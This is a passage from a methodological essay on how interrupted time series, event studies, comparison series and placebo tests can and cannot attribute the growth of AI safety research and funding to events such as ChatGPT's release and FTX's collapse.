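The original tutorial multiplied X by T instead of T − T₀, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected in a corrigendum. Both formulas fit the same lines, but in the original, β₂ measures the gap between the pre-event and post-event lines at T = 0, long before the event. If an event in month 20 raises a series by 10 and its slope by 2 a month, the original formula gives β₂ = 10 − 2 × 20 = −30, which looks like a large fall.

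For safety's share of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, Y is the logarithm of the share, so the slopes are growth rates, and T₀ is 2024. The regression gives:

| Term | Meaning | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | Growth before 2024 | 40% a year | 20% to 63% |
| β₂ | Jump in 2024 | 2.1-fold | 1.05-fold to 4.1-fold |
| β₃ | Change in the yearly growth factor | × 1.01 | × 0.70 to × 1.48 |

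The interval for the jump only just excludes 1, the value that would mean no jump, and it is probably too narrow because the series has only eight values.

An analysis of this kind has six steps:

1. Before looking at the series, write down the event date, the expected lag, the direction of the effect, and whether it should change the level, the slope or both.
2. Check whether anyone changed how the data were collected or recorded around the event.
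3. Fit the earlier trend and add the level and slope terms.
4. Adjust for seasons.
5. Check whether the errors are correlated from one period to the next, and adjust for this if the series is long enough.
6. Report the estimates with their intervals, then repeat the analysis with other plausible lags and trends.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against using the outcome data to choose the form of the effect. For the smoking ban, earlier medical evidence suggested an immediate change in level. For ChatGPT and conference papers, it would have been reasonable to predict that safety's share would rise in 2024, with 2023 as a transition year because some of that year's deadlines fell before the release. Leaving 2023 out of the earlier trend lowers the projected share for 2024 from 2.0% to 1.8%.

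Seasons matter for monthly forum posts and applications to MATS, but not for yearly conference counts. If a study covers more summers after the event than before it, the summer peak could look like an effect of the event. In the Italian data, adjusting for seasons and for extra scatter in the counts barely changed the estimate but widened its interval from 8–14% to 5–16%.

### How many observations are needed

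The model needs at least two observations on each side of the event, because a slope can't be estimated from a single point. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) cites rules of thumb with minimums of six, eight or twelve. The conference series has five observations before 2024 and three from 2024 on.

A large sample in each period doesn't make up for having few periods. Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied the mathematics scores of about 43,000 Dutch pupils who had taken only three tests since the first Covid-19 lockdown. In the basic model, pupils learned more slowly after the lockdown, with a slope change of −7.3 points. When the researchers changed the model to allow for learning slowing with age, the estimate became +24.8. In the same way, classifying 55,794 papers makes each year's share more precise but still leaves only eight years.

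Correlated errors are also hard to detect in short series. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated series of 6 to 100 points and found that every method underestimated the correlation in short ones, so the confidence intervals were usually too narrow. The most common test detected a very strong correlation of 0.8 in only 26% of series with 24 points, and never detected it in series with fewer than 12. For series that short, they recommend ordinary regression without a correction for correlation, because the corrections make the intervals even worse.

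The choice of method can decide whether a result looks convincing. When Turner and colleagues analyzed 34 months of hospital infections before and after a change in cleaning, the p-value for the drop in level ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, depending on the method.

In *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025), simulated studies with 10 periods gave unreliable results, and Linden advises caution with fewer than 20. With 20 periods and a correlation of 0.5, the level had to rise by 30%, or three times the random variation in each period, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% statistical power).

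The jump in safety's share is about four times the yearly scatter, which would be large enough to detect in a 20-year record. But in some of Linden's simulations, effects had to be up to four times as large to be detected with 10 periods as with 20. Changes in slope are also harder to detect than changes in level when a series is short.

Monthly preprint counts would allow a better test. A series from January 2019 to November 2026 would have 47 months before ChatGPT's release and 48 after it, although counts in neighboring months are likely to be correlated. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* (Beard, Brown and Shahab, 2025) provides free tools for simulating such a series and estimating statistical power in advance. Beard, Brown and Shahab note that researchers rarely report this calculation.

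### Published studies of ChatGPT and AI

Most published before-and-after studies measure news coverage or writing style, not the amount of safety research. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports the largest change. The selected news sites published an average of 132 articles about AI a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month in the six months after it. This comparison of averages doesn't remove any earlier trend, but steady growth could explain the whole increase only if coverage had already been growing by about 36% a month.

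Coverage of AI can grow without more concern about its dangers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles on AI by the type of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased most, those about long-term risks increased modestly, and the majority of articles made no central argument about risk. The study charts cumulative totals, which never fall, so a faster rate of publication appears only as a steeper line.

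*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) is the best example of a study designed in advance. It tested whether em-dashes, which language models use often, became more common in medical preprints after ChatGPT's release. The preregistered model covered 24 quarters and showed almost no trend before the release. The slope then rose by 0.199 a quarter on the model's scale (95% interval 0.178 to 0.220), but there was no upward jump at the release. The share of preprints that the study counted stayed around 4% for three quarters, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. A model that allowed only an immediate jump would have misrepresented this gradual change. Safety research could have responded to ChatGPT gradually too, as researchers learned to use language models and began new projects.

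*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) tested 175 features of headlines against two release dates, using 350 regressions. If neither release had any effect, about 18 of the tests for an immediate change would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The same problem would arise if someone tested every safety topic, conference and forum against ChatGPT's release and reported only the changes that stood out.

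Daily data can show more precisely when a series changed. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) fitted level and slope terms to the daily sentiment and topics of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, using OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the event. A researcher could do the same with the share of LessWrong posts about AI.

An even shorter window can rule out almost every other event as the cause of a change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. No self-described expert raised theirs. The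 event is the obvious explanation for a change within hours, but the audience had chosen to attend, and a same-day survey can't show whether their new views lasted.

### Event studies in finance and economics

An event study lines up many series on the dates of similar events and averages what happened around them. In finance, the usual outcome is a company's share price. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the standard method:

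1. Choose the event and the days to examine around it, known as the event window.
2. Use an earlier period to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the stock market.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return on each day in the window. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Average the abnormal returns across all the events and compare the result with ordinary variation.

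MacKinlay applied this to 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies, estimating expected returns from the 250 trading days before each 41-day window. On the day of the announcement, shares rose an average of 0.97% more than expected when earnings beat analysts' forecasts, and fell an average of 0.68% more than expected when earnings fell short. Both effects were more than six times their standard errors.

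The method works in finance because investors can react to news within minutes. A safety paper prompted by a new model may appear a year or two later, after many other events have also affected the count. Financial studies can also compare each event with hundreds of ordinary days, whereas the conference series has only five years before 2024.

Longer intervals between observations make an event's effect much harder to detect. For 50 companies and a true effect of 1%, MacKinlay puts the chance of detecting it at 94% with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data. The chance falls because the effect stays the same size while unrelated price changes add up over a longer interval. The same calculation would give about 6% for yearly data, just above the 5% rate of false alarms.

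For AI safety, grants to individual research groups suit this method better than ChatGPT's release because they happen on many different dates. This invented example shows how many papers each group published above or below the expected number:

| Group | Two years before grant | One year before | Year of grant | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grant in 2017 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +3 | +5 |
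| B, grant in 2020 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| C, grant in 2022 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +4 | +4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +5 |

The averages before the grant matter as much as those after it. *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* (Miller, 2023) describes them as a type of placebo test, because an event shouldn't have effects before it happens. If the averages had been −4, −2 and 0 up to the year of the grant, the groups would already have been growing, perhaps because funders prefer groups that are doing well.

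A rise before the event can also be a real effect of the event if people anticipated it. A group that expects a grant may start hiring before the money arrives. Sun and Shapiro, in *Linear Panel Event Studies*, point out that researchers can't tell from the data whether a rise reflects anticipation or a trend that was already different. Records of when each group first heard about its grant would help tell them apart.

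*Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) examines laws, adopted by US states at different times, that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. An average for all the years after adoption showed no clear effect on divorce. The event study showed that the laws raised the rate by about 0.3 divorces per 1,000 people in the first seven years, but eventually lowered it by about 0.4. An average for all the years after a large safety grant could likewise hide a temporary rise in the number of papers.

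States that hadn't yet changed their laws helped show what would have happened without the change. ChatGPT reached almost every AI researcher at the same time, so there is no similar group that it reached later. Estimating its effect requires a comparison series that it affected much less.

### Comparison series

A comparison series is exposed to the same general conditions as the series of interest but not to the event. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a study in which respected doctors encouraged colleagues to use better drugs for heart attacks. Prescribing improved, but it also improved at hospitals that took no part. Without those hospitals for comparison, researchers would have credited the program with a change that was happening anyway.

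Difference-in-differences is the simplest way to use a comparison:

effect = (change in the series of interest) − (change in the comparison series)

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that both series would have changed by the same amount without the event. Whether this is plausible depends on the scale used to measure the change. From 2023 to 2024, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose by 269, while the number of all accepted papers rose by 2,286. Subtracting the second increase from the first would imply that ChatGPT prevented 2,017 safety papers, which is absurd. For series of such different sizes, comparing growth rates makes more sense, either by taking logarithms or by dividing one series' after-to-before ratio by the other's.

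Safety's share was already growing by 40% a year before 2024, though, so the trends weren't parallel in percentage terms either. A controlled interrupted time series allows for this by assuming that the earlier difference in growth would have continued. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) found in simulations that one of the most reliable methods was to subtract the comparison from the series of interest and analyze the result as a single interrupted time series. If both series are in logarithms, this is the same as analyzing the logarithm of safety's share of all papers. The paper also found that researchers often can't detect when the assumption about trends is wrong.

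The total number of machine learning papers is the easiest comparison for safety papers, because the same conferences publish both. This comparison accounts for larger conferences and faster writing, but ChatGPT also brought people and money into machine learning as a whole, so dividing by total growth removes part of any effect ChatGPT had on safety research. The total also includes the safety papers, and without them it grew by 31% in 2024 instead of 35%.

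Fairness research is closer in subject to safety and also depends on how much researchers care about AI's effects on society. But ChatGPT gave fairness researchers a new system to study, and some of them may have moved into safety. Suppose each topic has 100 papers, and researchers then write 20 safety papers in place of 20 fairness papers. Safety now has 120 papers and fairness has 80, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 40 papers even though safety gained only 20.

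For funding, other philanthropic causes can serve as a comparison. Coefficient Giving's grants for global health respond to some of the same conditions as its AI grants, such as the wealth of its main donors. But money that moves from global health to AI would count twice, as the fairness papers did. The funder's other causes are also a poor comparison for testing the effect of FTX's collapse, because the collapse hurt many causes that effective altruists support. Foundations that never funded AI safety are less exposed to these problems, but they may follow different trends.

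Every comparison has some of these problems, so it is worth using at least two. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* used Scotland as the main comparison for a health reform in England and repeated the analysis with Wales. For safety research, similar results from comparisons as different as fairness papers and robotics papers would be more convincing than a result from either alone. A small number of comparisons can still mislead, because each has its own ups and downs. Abadie and colleagues warn that, for this reason, comparing just one affected state with one unaffected state is likely to be misleading.

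#### Synthetic control

Synthetic control combines several comparison series into one. It chooses weights, usually positive and adding up to 100%, that make the combination match the series of interest as closely as possible before the event. In this invented example, the synthetic series is half topic A and half topic B, with every series set to 100 in the first year:

| Year | Topic A | Topic B | Synthetic series | Safety |
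|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 160 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 144 | 256 | 200 | 196 |
| 4, after the event | 173 | 410 | 291 | 500 |

Neither topic matches safety well by itself, but together they follow it closely until year 3. The estimated effect in year 4 is 500 − 291 = 209.

A close match is less reassuring with only five earlier years and dozens of topics, because some combination will probably match by chance. The synthetic series also can't grow faster than its fastest component, so it may be unable to match a field that started very small and grew quickly.

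Researchers usually check the result by repeating the analysis on each comparison topic as if the event had affected it. If the gap is larger for safety than for every comparison topic, the event is a more plausible cause. But with only nine comparison topics, safety would have the largest gap by chance one time in ten, so the check needs at least 19 comparison topics to reach the usual 5% threshold.

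### How much of the 2024 jump remains

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose 3.7-fold from 2023 to 2024. Two adjustments remove the growth that a simple comparison would expect anyway:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in safety papers | 370 / 101 | 3.66 |
| Divide by growth in all accepted papers | 3.66 / (8,905 / 6,619) | 2.72 |
| Divide by the earlier yearly growth in safety's share | 2.72 / 1.40 | 1.95 |

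The second row is a difference-in-differences estimate in percentage terms, and the third also allows for safety's faster growth before 2024. Given the conferences' actual growth, there would have been about 190 safety papers in 2024 if safety's share had kept growing by 40% a year. There were 370, about 180 more.

The regression gave a slightly larger jump of 2.1 because it starts from the fitted trend, while this calculation starts from the actual share in 2023, which was a little above the trend. The remainder also depends on which years we use for the earlier trend. It falls to 1.7 if we use only the growth in share from 2022 to 2023, and rises to 2.1 if we leave out 2019, which had nine papers.

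Dividing by the total number of accepted papers may remove part of ChatGPT's effect. That total grew by 35% in 2024, compared with an average of 25% a year from 2019 to 2023. If ChatGPT caused all of the extra growth, correcting for this would raise the remainder from 1.95 to about 2.1.

Chance could still explain much of the remainder. Safety's actual share in 2024 was 4.2%, which is within the 95% prediction interval of 0.8% to 5.1% based on the trend from 2019 to 2023.

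Even if the remainder is real, it combines any effect of ChatGPT with everything else that changed safety's share during those months, such as the release of GPT-4, earlier grants and authors who began to describe existing work as safety research. It therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT nearly doubled safety research. It also covers only papers at three conferences, so it can't show that the number of safety researchers or their funding doubled. Earlier funding, books and AI systems may have helped create the trend, so the two adjustments may have removed some of their effects.

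## When events are few and fall close together

FTX, whose Future Fund backed AI safety, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, on 30 November. Measuring either event's effect on the field requires separating it from the other's.

A yearly series can't separate the effects of two events that happen in the same year. Suppose a researcher adds two variables to a before-and-after regression, one that switches from 0 to 1 when FTX collapses and another that switches when ChatGPT comes out. Both switch in the same year, so they are identical, and the data determine only the sum of the two effects. If the number of grants falls by 10, the collapse may have cut it by 10 while ChatGPT did nothing, or the collapse may have cut it by 50 while ChatGPT added 40. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and a longer series doesn't help. Quarterly and monthly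 data have the same problem, because both events happened in November 2022.

The regression could separate the two if the researcher assumed, for example, that the collapse had an immediate effect and ChatGPT a gradual one, but the separate estimates would then depend on that assumption rather than on the data. Daily data would help only for series that respond within 19 days, such as forum posts.

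The funding shock also lasted longer than a day. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. The pause lasted until around the end of December, so it overlapped with ChatGPT's first month.

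GPT-4 and the pause letter followed in March 2023, and the statement on extinction risk from the heads of AI companies followed in May. That makes five events in less than seven months, and they weren't independent. The letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so part of the effect attributed to the letter may be due to GPT-4.

A similar cluster occurred in 2014 and 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk's $10 million gift and Open Philanthropy's first decision to prioritize AI risk all came within about a year. The number of technical organizations in McAleese's table then doubled in 2016, from 5 to 10. The timing is consistent with these events together having contributed to the growth, but their dates are too close to show how much each one contributed.

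### What each event predicts

FTX's collapse took away money, so it should have led to fewer grants and stalled hiring. ChatGPT attracted attention, so it should have led to more applicants and more papers by people with no earlier connection to the field. These differences can help tell the two causes apart when their dates are too close together.

| Series | If FTX's collapse mattered | If ChatGPT mattered | What happened |
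|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Fall | Rise after a delay | Open Philanthropy's fell by about a third in 2023 |
| Applications to funders | Rise, from stranded grantees | Rise, from newcomers | The Long-Term Future Fund's rose 30% in early 2023 |
| Places in training programs | Stall | Rise if money is available | MATS stayed at about 60 from summer 2023 to the next winter |
| Applications to training programs | Little change | Rise | MATS's more than doubled by summer 2023, and again by summer 2024 |
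| New technical organizations | Fall | Rise after a delay | 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023, 15 in 2024 |
| Papers by outside authors | Little change | Rise from 2024 | Rose at least sevenfold |

The fall in grants fits FTX's collapse, but there were other reasons for it. Open Philanthropy said that its capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. It was also short of staff. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) reports that only one Open Philanthropy grantmaker worked mainly on technical AI safety in September 2023. Meanwhile, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023, up from about $18 million. It might have been responding to ChatGPT or filling the gap that FTX left, and the totals alone can't show which.

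Counts of applications to funders can't separate the effects of the two events, because both should have increased applications. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives averages of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The largest increase came before most of the effects of either event could appear. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that FTX's collapse had brought in more applications. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people affected by the collapse to apply there too. Funders could separate the causes by asking applicants whether they had ever held a Future Fund grant.

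The rise didn't last, either. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 911 applications in all of 2023, or 76 a month, only 10% more than in 2022.

At MATS, the collapse could explain the number of places and ChatGPT the number of applications. Rocket and colleagues report that a lack of funding kept the winter 2023–24 program from admitting as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Cutting the stipend paid for about 18 places beyond the roughly 45 that MATS would otherwise have had.

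MATS took applications for summer 2023 from 8 April to 7 May, according to an EA Forum announcement, just after the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter. The Longterm Wiki lists 461 applicants for that cohort, compared with at most about 190 a year earlier. MATS then counted 1,184 for summer 2024. If these figures are comparable, applications grew about 2.5-fold each year. But MATS had taken open applications only since summer 2022, so there is no earlier growth rate for comparison, and new programs often grow fast. MATS also advertised more widely for summer 2023.

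The number of new organizations fell and then recovered, as it might if FTX's collapse first reduced it and ChatGPT's release later increased it. But the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the change. If 13 organizations opened in an average year, each independently, counts of 10 and 15 would both be ordinary. Some people who founded organizations in 2023 had also secured their funding before FTX failed.

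The best evidence for ChatGPT's influence is the rise in safety papers by outsiders, meaning authors with no known link to the safety community. They wrote about 880 of the 1,329 safety papers at the three large conferences before 2026. Only 215 safety papers of any kind appeared from 2019 to 2023, so outsiders wrote at least 665 in 2024 and 2025. Their output therefore rose at least sevenfold, from at most 43 papers a year to more than 330. If the number of all safety papers had followed its earlier trend, the same comparison would give only about a fivefold rise. A shortage of grants can't explain the increase in outsiders' papers, but GPT-4 and the public statements of spring 2023 can explain it as well as ChatGPT can.

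Papers from inside the community rose too, by a factor of at least 2.7 on the same calculation. This doesn't show that FTX's collapse was harmless, because grants from 2022 were still paying for research that appeared in 2024.

#### Comparing groups that only one event affected

Splitting a series by exposure to each event works better than looking at totals. ChatGPT affected all safety organizations, but only some had relied on the Future Fund, and these can be identified from archived copies of its website. Suppose that in 2023, staff grew by 5% at organizations with Future Fund grants and by 25% at the others. If the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the Fund's collapse, the difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of the collapse, separate from that of ChatGPT, which came out in the same month.

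Comparing organizations that took FTX money with those that didn't would probably underestimate the harm from FTX's collapse, because it misses any harm that both groups suffered. Open Philanthropy rescued some Future Fund grantees and raised its standards for everyone, so organizations that had never taken FTX money also lost funding.

Biosecurity is a second comparison, because the Future Fund supported it and Open Philanthropy's pause covered it, but ChatGPT was much less relevant to it. If grants for AI safety and biosecurity fell together in early 2023 and AI safety grants then recovered faster, the shared fall would point to FTX's collapse and the faster recovery to progress in AI.

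### Placebo dates

One way to judge whether growth after an event was unusual is to repeat the analysis for dates when the event didn't happen. The researcher measures growth after every possible date, including the real one, and ranks the results. Then

p = number of dates with growth at least as high as after the real event / number of possible dates

The method is attractive for short series because it requires no assumption about how the scatter is distributed. But it assumes that, if the event had no effect, its year was equally likely to have any rank.

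McAleese's table of technical organizations has values for 2010 to 2025 and therefore 15 yearly growth rates. Here are the highest, measured as new organizations divided by those active at the start of the year:

| Rank | Year | Active at start | New | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2021 | 16 | 9 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 2022 | 25 | 14 | 56.0% |
| 4 | 2011 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
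| 5 | 2024 | 49 | 15 | 31% |
| 6 | 2023 | 39 | 10 | 26% |

Six of the 15 years had growth at least as high as 2023's, so p is 6/15, or 0.40, if ChatGPT's effect should appear in that year. If it should appear in 2024, p is 5/15, or 0.33. Neither result suggests that growth was unusual after ChatGPT's release.

With only 15 possible dates, the placebo test can't give a p-value below 1/15, or 6.7%, so no event could have passed the usual 5% threshold, however large its effect. Even 2016, when the field doubled, doesn't pass. A p-value of 5% requires at least 20 possible dates. The conference series has seven growth rates, so its lowest possible p-value is 14%. Failing a placebo test on yearly data is therefore very weak evidence that an event had no effect.

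Monthly data don't fully solve this, even though 15 years contain 180 months. A researcher would usually compare long periods before and after each date, perhaps 12 months each, so dates one month apart share nearly all their data. If growth looks exceptional after March 2023, it will probably look exceptional after February and April too. The real date may therefore rank tenth or fifteenth even if the event had a large effect.

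The ranking also treats every year as equally informative. The year 2011 ranks fourth in the table, and the number of organizations rose from three to four that year because McAleese lists a single researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, as an organization.

Some of the placebo years aren't true placebos, because something probably did cause the growth of 2016, 2021 and 2022. Dropping those years would move 2023 up to third place, but it would also cut the number of dates to 12 and raise the smallest possible p-value to 8.3%.

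Several events together can provide evidence that a single event can't. There are 455 ways to choose 3 years out of 15, so if someone named three events in advance and they fell in the three years with the fastest growth, the p-value would be 1/455, or about 0.2%.

### Choosing events because growth followed them

That calculation is worthless if the person chose the events after seeing the growth rates. Someone who has read the table can pick AlphaGo for 2016, Anthropic's founding for 2021 and the Future Fund for 2022, and choosing this way will give 1/455 even if the growth rates are random numbers.

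People who write a field's history usually do something like this, though less deliberately. They know when the field grew and look for what happened just before. Suppose there are ten candidate events, each in a different one of the 15 years, and none had any effect. An event chosen in advance has a 20% chance of falling in one of the three years of fastest growth. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 98%, so a historian who can choose among them will almost always find a convincing cause.

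In every year from 2014 to 2025 except 2018 and 2019, there was at least one event that people credit with AI safety's growth. If an event can take up to a year to have an effect, only growth in 2019 would lack a candidate explanation, and OpenAI's decision that February to withhold the full version of GPT-2 could be one.

Histories also tend to leave out similar events that had no visible effect. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017, a very large grant for the time. McAleese's table lists only three new technical organizations from 2017 through 2019. If growth had taken off in 2018, the grant would probably be a standard explanation for it.

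The solution is to choose events by a rule that doesn't depend on growth, such as every AI safety grant above a certain size or every model that set a record on a particular test. Alternatively, someone who hasn't seen the series could choose the events. Researchers can still predict the effects of recent events. There has barely been time for conference papers to reflect Claude Mythos Preview or the OpenAI Foundation's first grants, so a researcher could write down now which series should rise in 2027, and by how much.

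### When growth comes before its cause

When funders act on forecasts, a before-and-after comparison can badly understate the effect of the event they were expecting. In an invented example, a funder gives $10 million a year. It expects a major advance in year 5 and plans to give $30 million a year from then on. To prepare, it gives $20 million in each of years 3 and 4. The advance raises giving in year 5 by $20 million compared with the original level, but a comparison with year 4 shows an effect of only $10 million. Extending the trend from years 1 to 4 predicts $25 million for year 5, which reduces the estimated effect to $5 million.

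In 2026, Coefficient Giving is funding organizations ahead of an expected wave of new donors, because the organizations need time to hire and plan before the money comes. It doesn't know how much the donors will give or when. In its letter about 2025, it wrote that it was also preparing for larger growth in 2027 and 2028. If the donors arrive in 2028, a chart will show the field growing before the new money arrives, even though the expectation of that money helped cause the growth. If they never arrive, the expectation will still have raised grants in 2026.

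A commenter on Open Philanthropy's 2022 announcement argued that if a funder can predict that it will have money for weaker projects later, it should probably start funding some of them now. Following this advice smooths a funder's giving over time, which makes it harder to date the cause of any change in giving.

Expectations also complicate the FTX case. Skoglund and Jona estimate that the collapse cost potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year in *expected* funding, far more than the Future Fund had given to AI safety. If people had founded organizations or left jobs because they counted on that money, the damage would be larger than the lost grants. The hope of FTX money could also have encouraged growth before the fund opened, including the surge of new organizations in 2021. Showing this would require evidence from 2021 that founders were already counting on the money.

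Sometimes growth in the field causes changes in funding. Open Philanthropy raised its standards in 2022 partly because the community it funded had grown. Coefficient Giving describes its larger totals in 2026 as a sign that it is finding more opportunities worth funding. Because growth influenced the funder in both cases, a correlation between grants and growth would exaggerate the grants' effect.

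Safety research has also influenced AI milestones, including ChatGPT, which people use to explain the field's growth. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers had helped develop. The method rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and it made the chatbot much more useful.

### Funders' stated reasons

Records of decisions can reveal causes that a data series can't. In a 2026 statement, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, gave two main reasons for expanding the organization's AI work. One was that transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected. Oehlsen had come to expect it sooner herself because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, the unprecedented revenue growth of leading AI companies and daily use of AI. The other reason was the expected wave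 of donors.

The statement makes some explanations less likely. It doesn't mention any single model release, so an event study of Coefficient Giving's grants around one would probably test the wrong kind of cause. It also identifies a cause that can't appear in any data series yet, because the new donors' money hasn't arrived.

But a sincere reason may explain little of the change. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew by a factor of 2.2, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, while its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grants grew by a factor of 2.1. Biosecurity grants passed $150 million in 2026 with months still to go, and the funder is also significantly expanding its work on global health and farm animals. AI grants did not pull clearly ahead of biosecurity in 2025, as they should have if worry about AI were the whole explanation. This suggests that something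 common to both causes mattered, such as more donors or faster grantmaking. Shorter AI forecasts may explain some of the growth in biosecurity, because AI could help people make biological weapons, but they hardly explain the growth in animal welfare work.

Staff capacity could be that common factor. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on scaling its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) explains that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A funder worried about AI may want to give more, but when it can do so depends on how many grantmakers it has and how quickly they make decisions. Coefficient Giving worked on speeding up its process in spring 2026. That fits the timing of the change better than a general shift in forecasts does, because in March it still thought its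 AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

The audience for Coefficient Giving's public statement also affects which true reasons come first and how much space they get. Coefficient Giving uses the statement to invite people to found organizations, apply for jobs and join the field, and urgency is a more persuasive reason to do so than a shorter approval process.

Statements from the time of a decision are usually better evidence than later accounts, because their writers don't yet know the outcome. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy said it would have to raise its standards because of FTX's collapse, its own reduced capital and the growing number of projects, but that it didn't know by how much. A historian writing in 2026 might easily mention FTX and leave out the other two reasons.

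Records are even more useful when they describe a calculation. To set its new standard, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made to AI safety and related causes over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders. It estimated that about 55% of its own past giving, by value, would still qualify. Yet it expected its total giving to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funders. FTX's collapse could therefore make it much harder for a typical applicant to get a grant, even if Open Philanthropy's total giving didn't fall.

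The Long-Term Future Fund's figures allow a rough check of such an estimate. Bergal and colleagues thought that 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants would have failed its new standard. The fund made about 250 grants in 2022 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023), so the new standard would have left about 180. In 2023 the fund made about 196, from more applications. The estimate was about right, which is a reason to take the fund's explanation seriously, although the new standard had several causes. On the EA Forum, the fund's managers blamed low donations mostly on FTX but partly on falls in technology shares and cryptocurrency.

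The most useful question to ask a funder is what it would have done otherwise, such as "How much would you have given if you hadn't expected new donors?" The answer is a number rather than the list of reasons people tend to give when asked "Why did you give more?", and several people who took part in the decision can answer separately. If their answers range from $400 million to $900 million, even they don't know how much each reason mattered.

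### How much one event can explain

Some events had effects that are clear without statistical analysis. The Future Fund stopped paying grants because it ran out of money. AI posts on LessWrong jumped in a single month, and many people who applied to SPAR in 2026 said news such as Claude Mythos had prompted them. The possible step in safety's share of conference papers also fits a sudden cause better than slowly growing interest, and an event like ChatGPT could reach thousands of researchers who had never read anything about AI safety.

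New organizations, applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and machine learning researchers' support for safety work were all rising before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT may have had such a large effect on papers only because earlier funding and research had given newcomers methods to use and results to build on.

When the effect of one cause depends on another, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a training program has 100 suitable applicants and 50 places. ChatGPT raises the number of applicants to 300, and a grant raises the number of places to 150. ChatGPT alone would add nobody, because the program is already full. The grant alone would add 50 people, and together they add 100. So ChatGPT accounts for either none or 50 of those 100 people, depending on whether the grant is already there, and the grant accounts for the rest.

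The answer also depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT. Another company might have released a similar chatbot a year later. Compared with the 2019–2023 trend in safety's share of papers, the three conferences had about 190 extra safety papers in 2024, 400 in 2025 and 520 in 2026. Suppose ChatGPT caused all of them. If nothing like it would ever have appeared, ChatGPT was responsible for about 1,100 papers by 2026. If a rival chatbot released a year later would have led to the same extra papers from 2025 on, ChatGPT was responsible for only the 190 or so in 2024. The paper counts are the same in both cases, so no test of those counts can show which figure is right.
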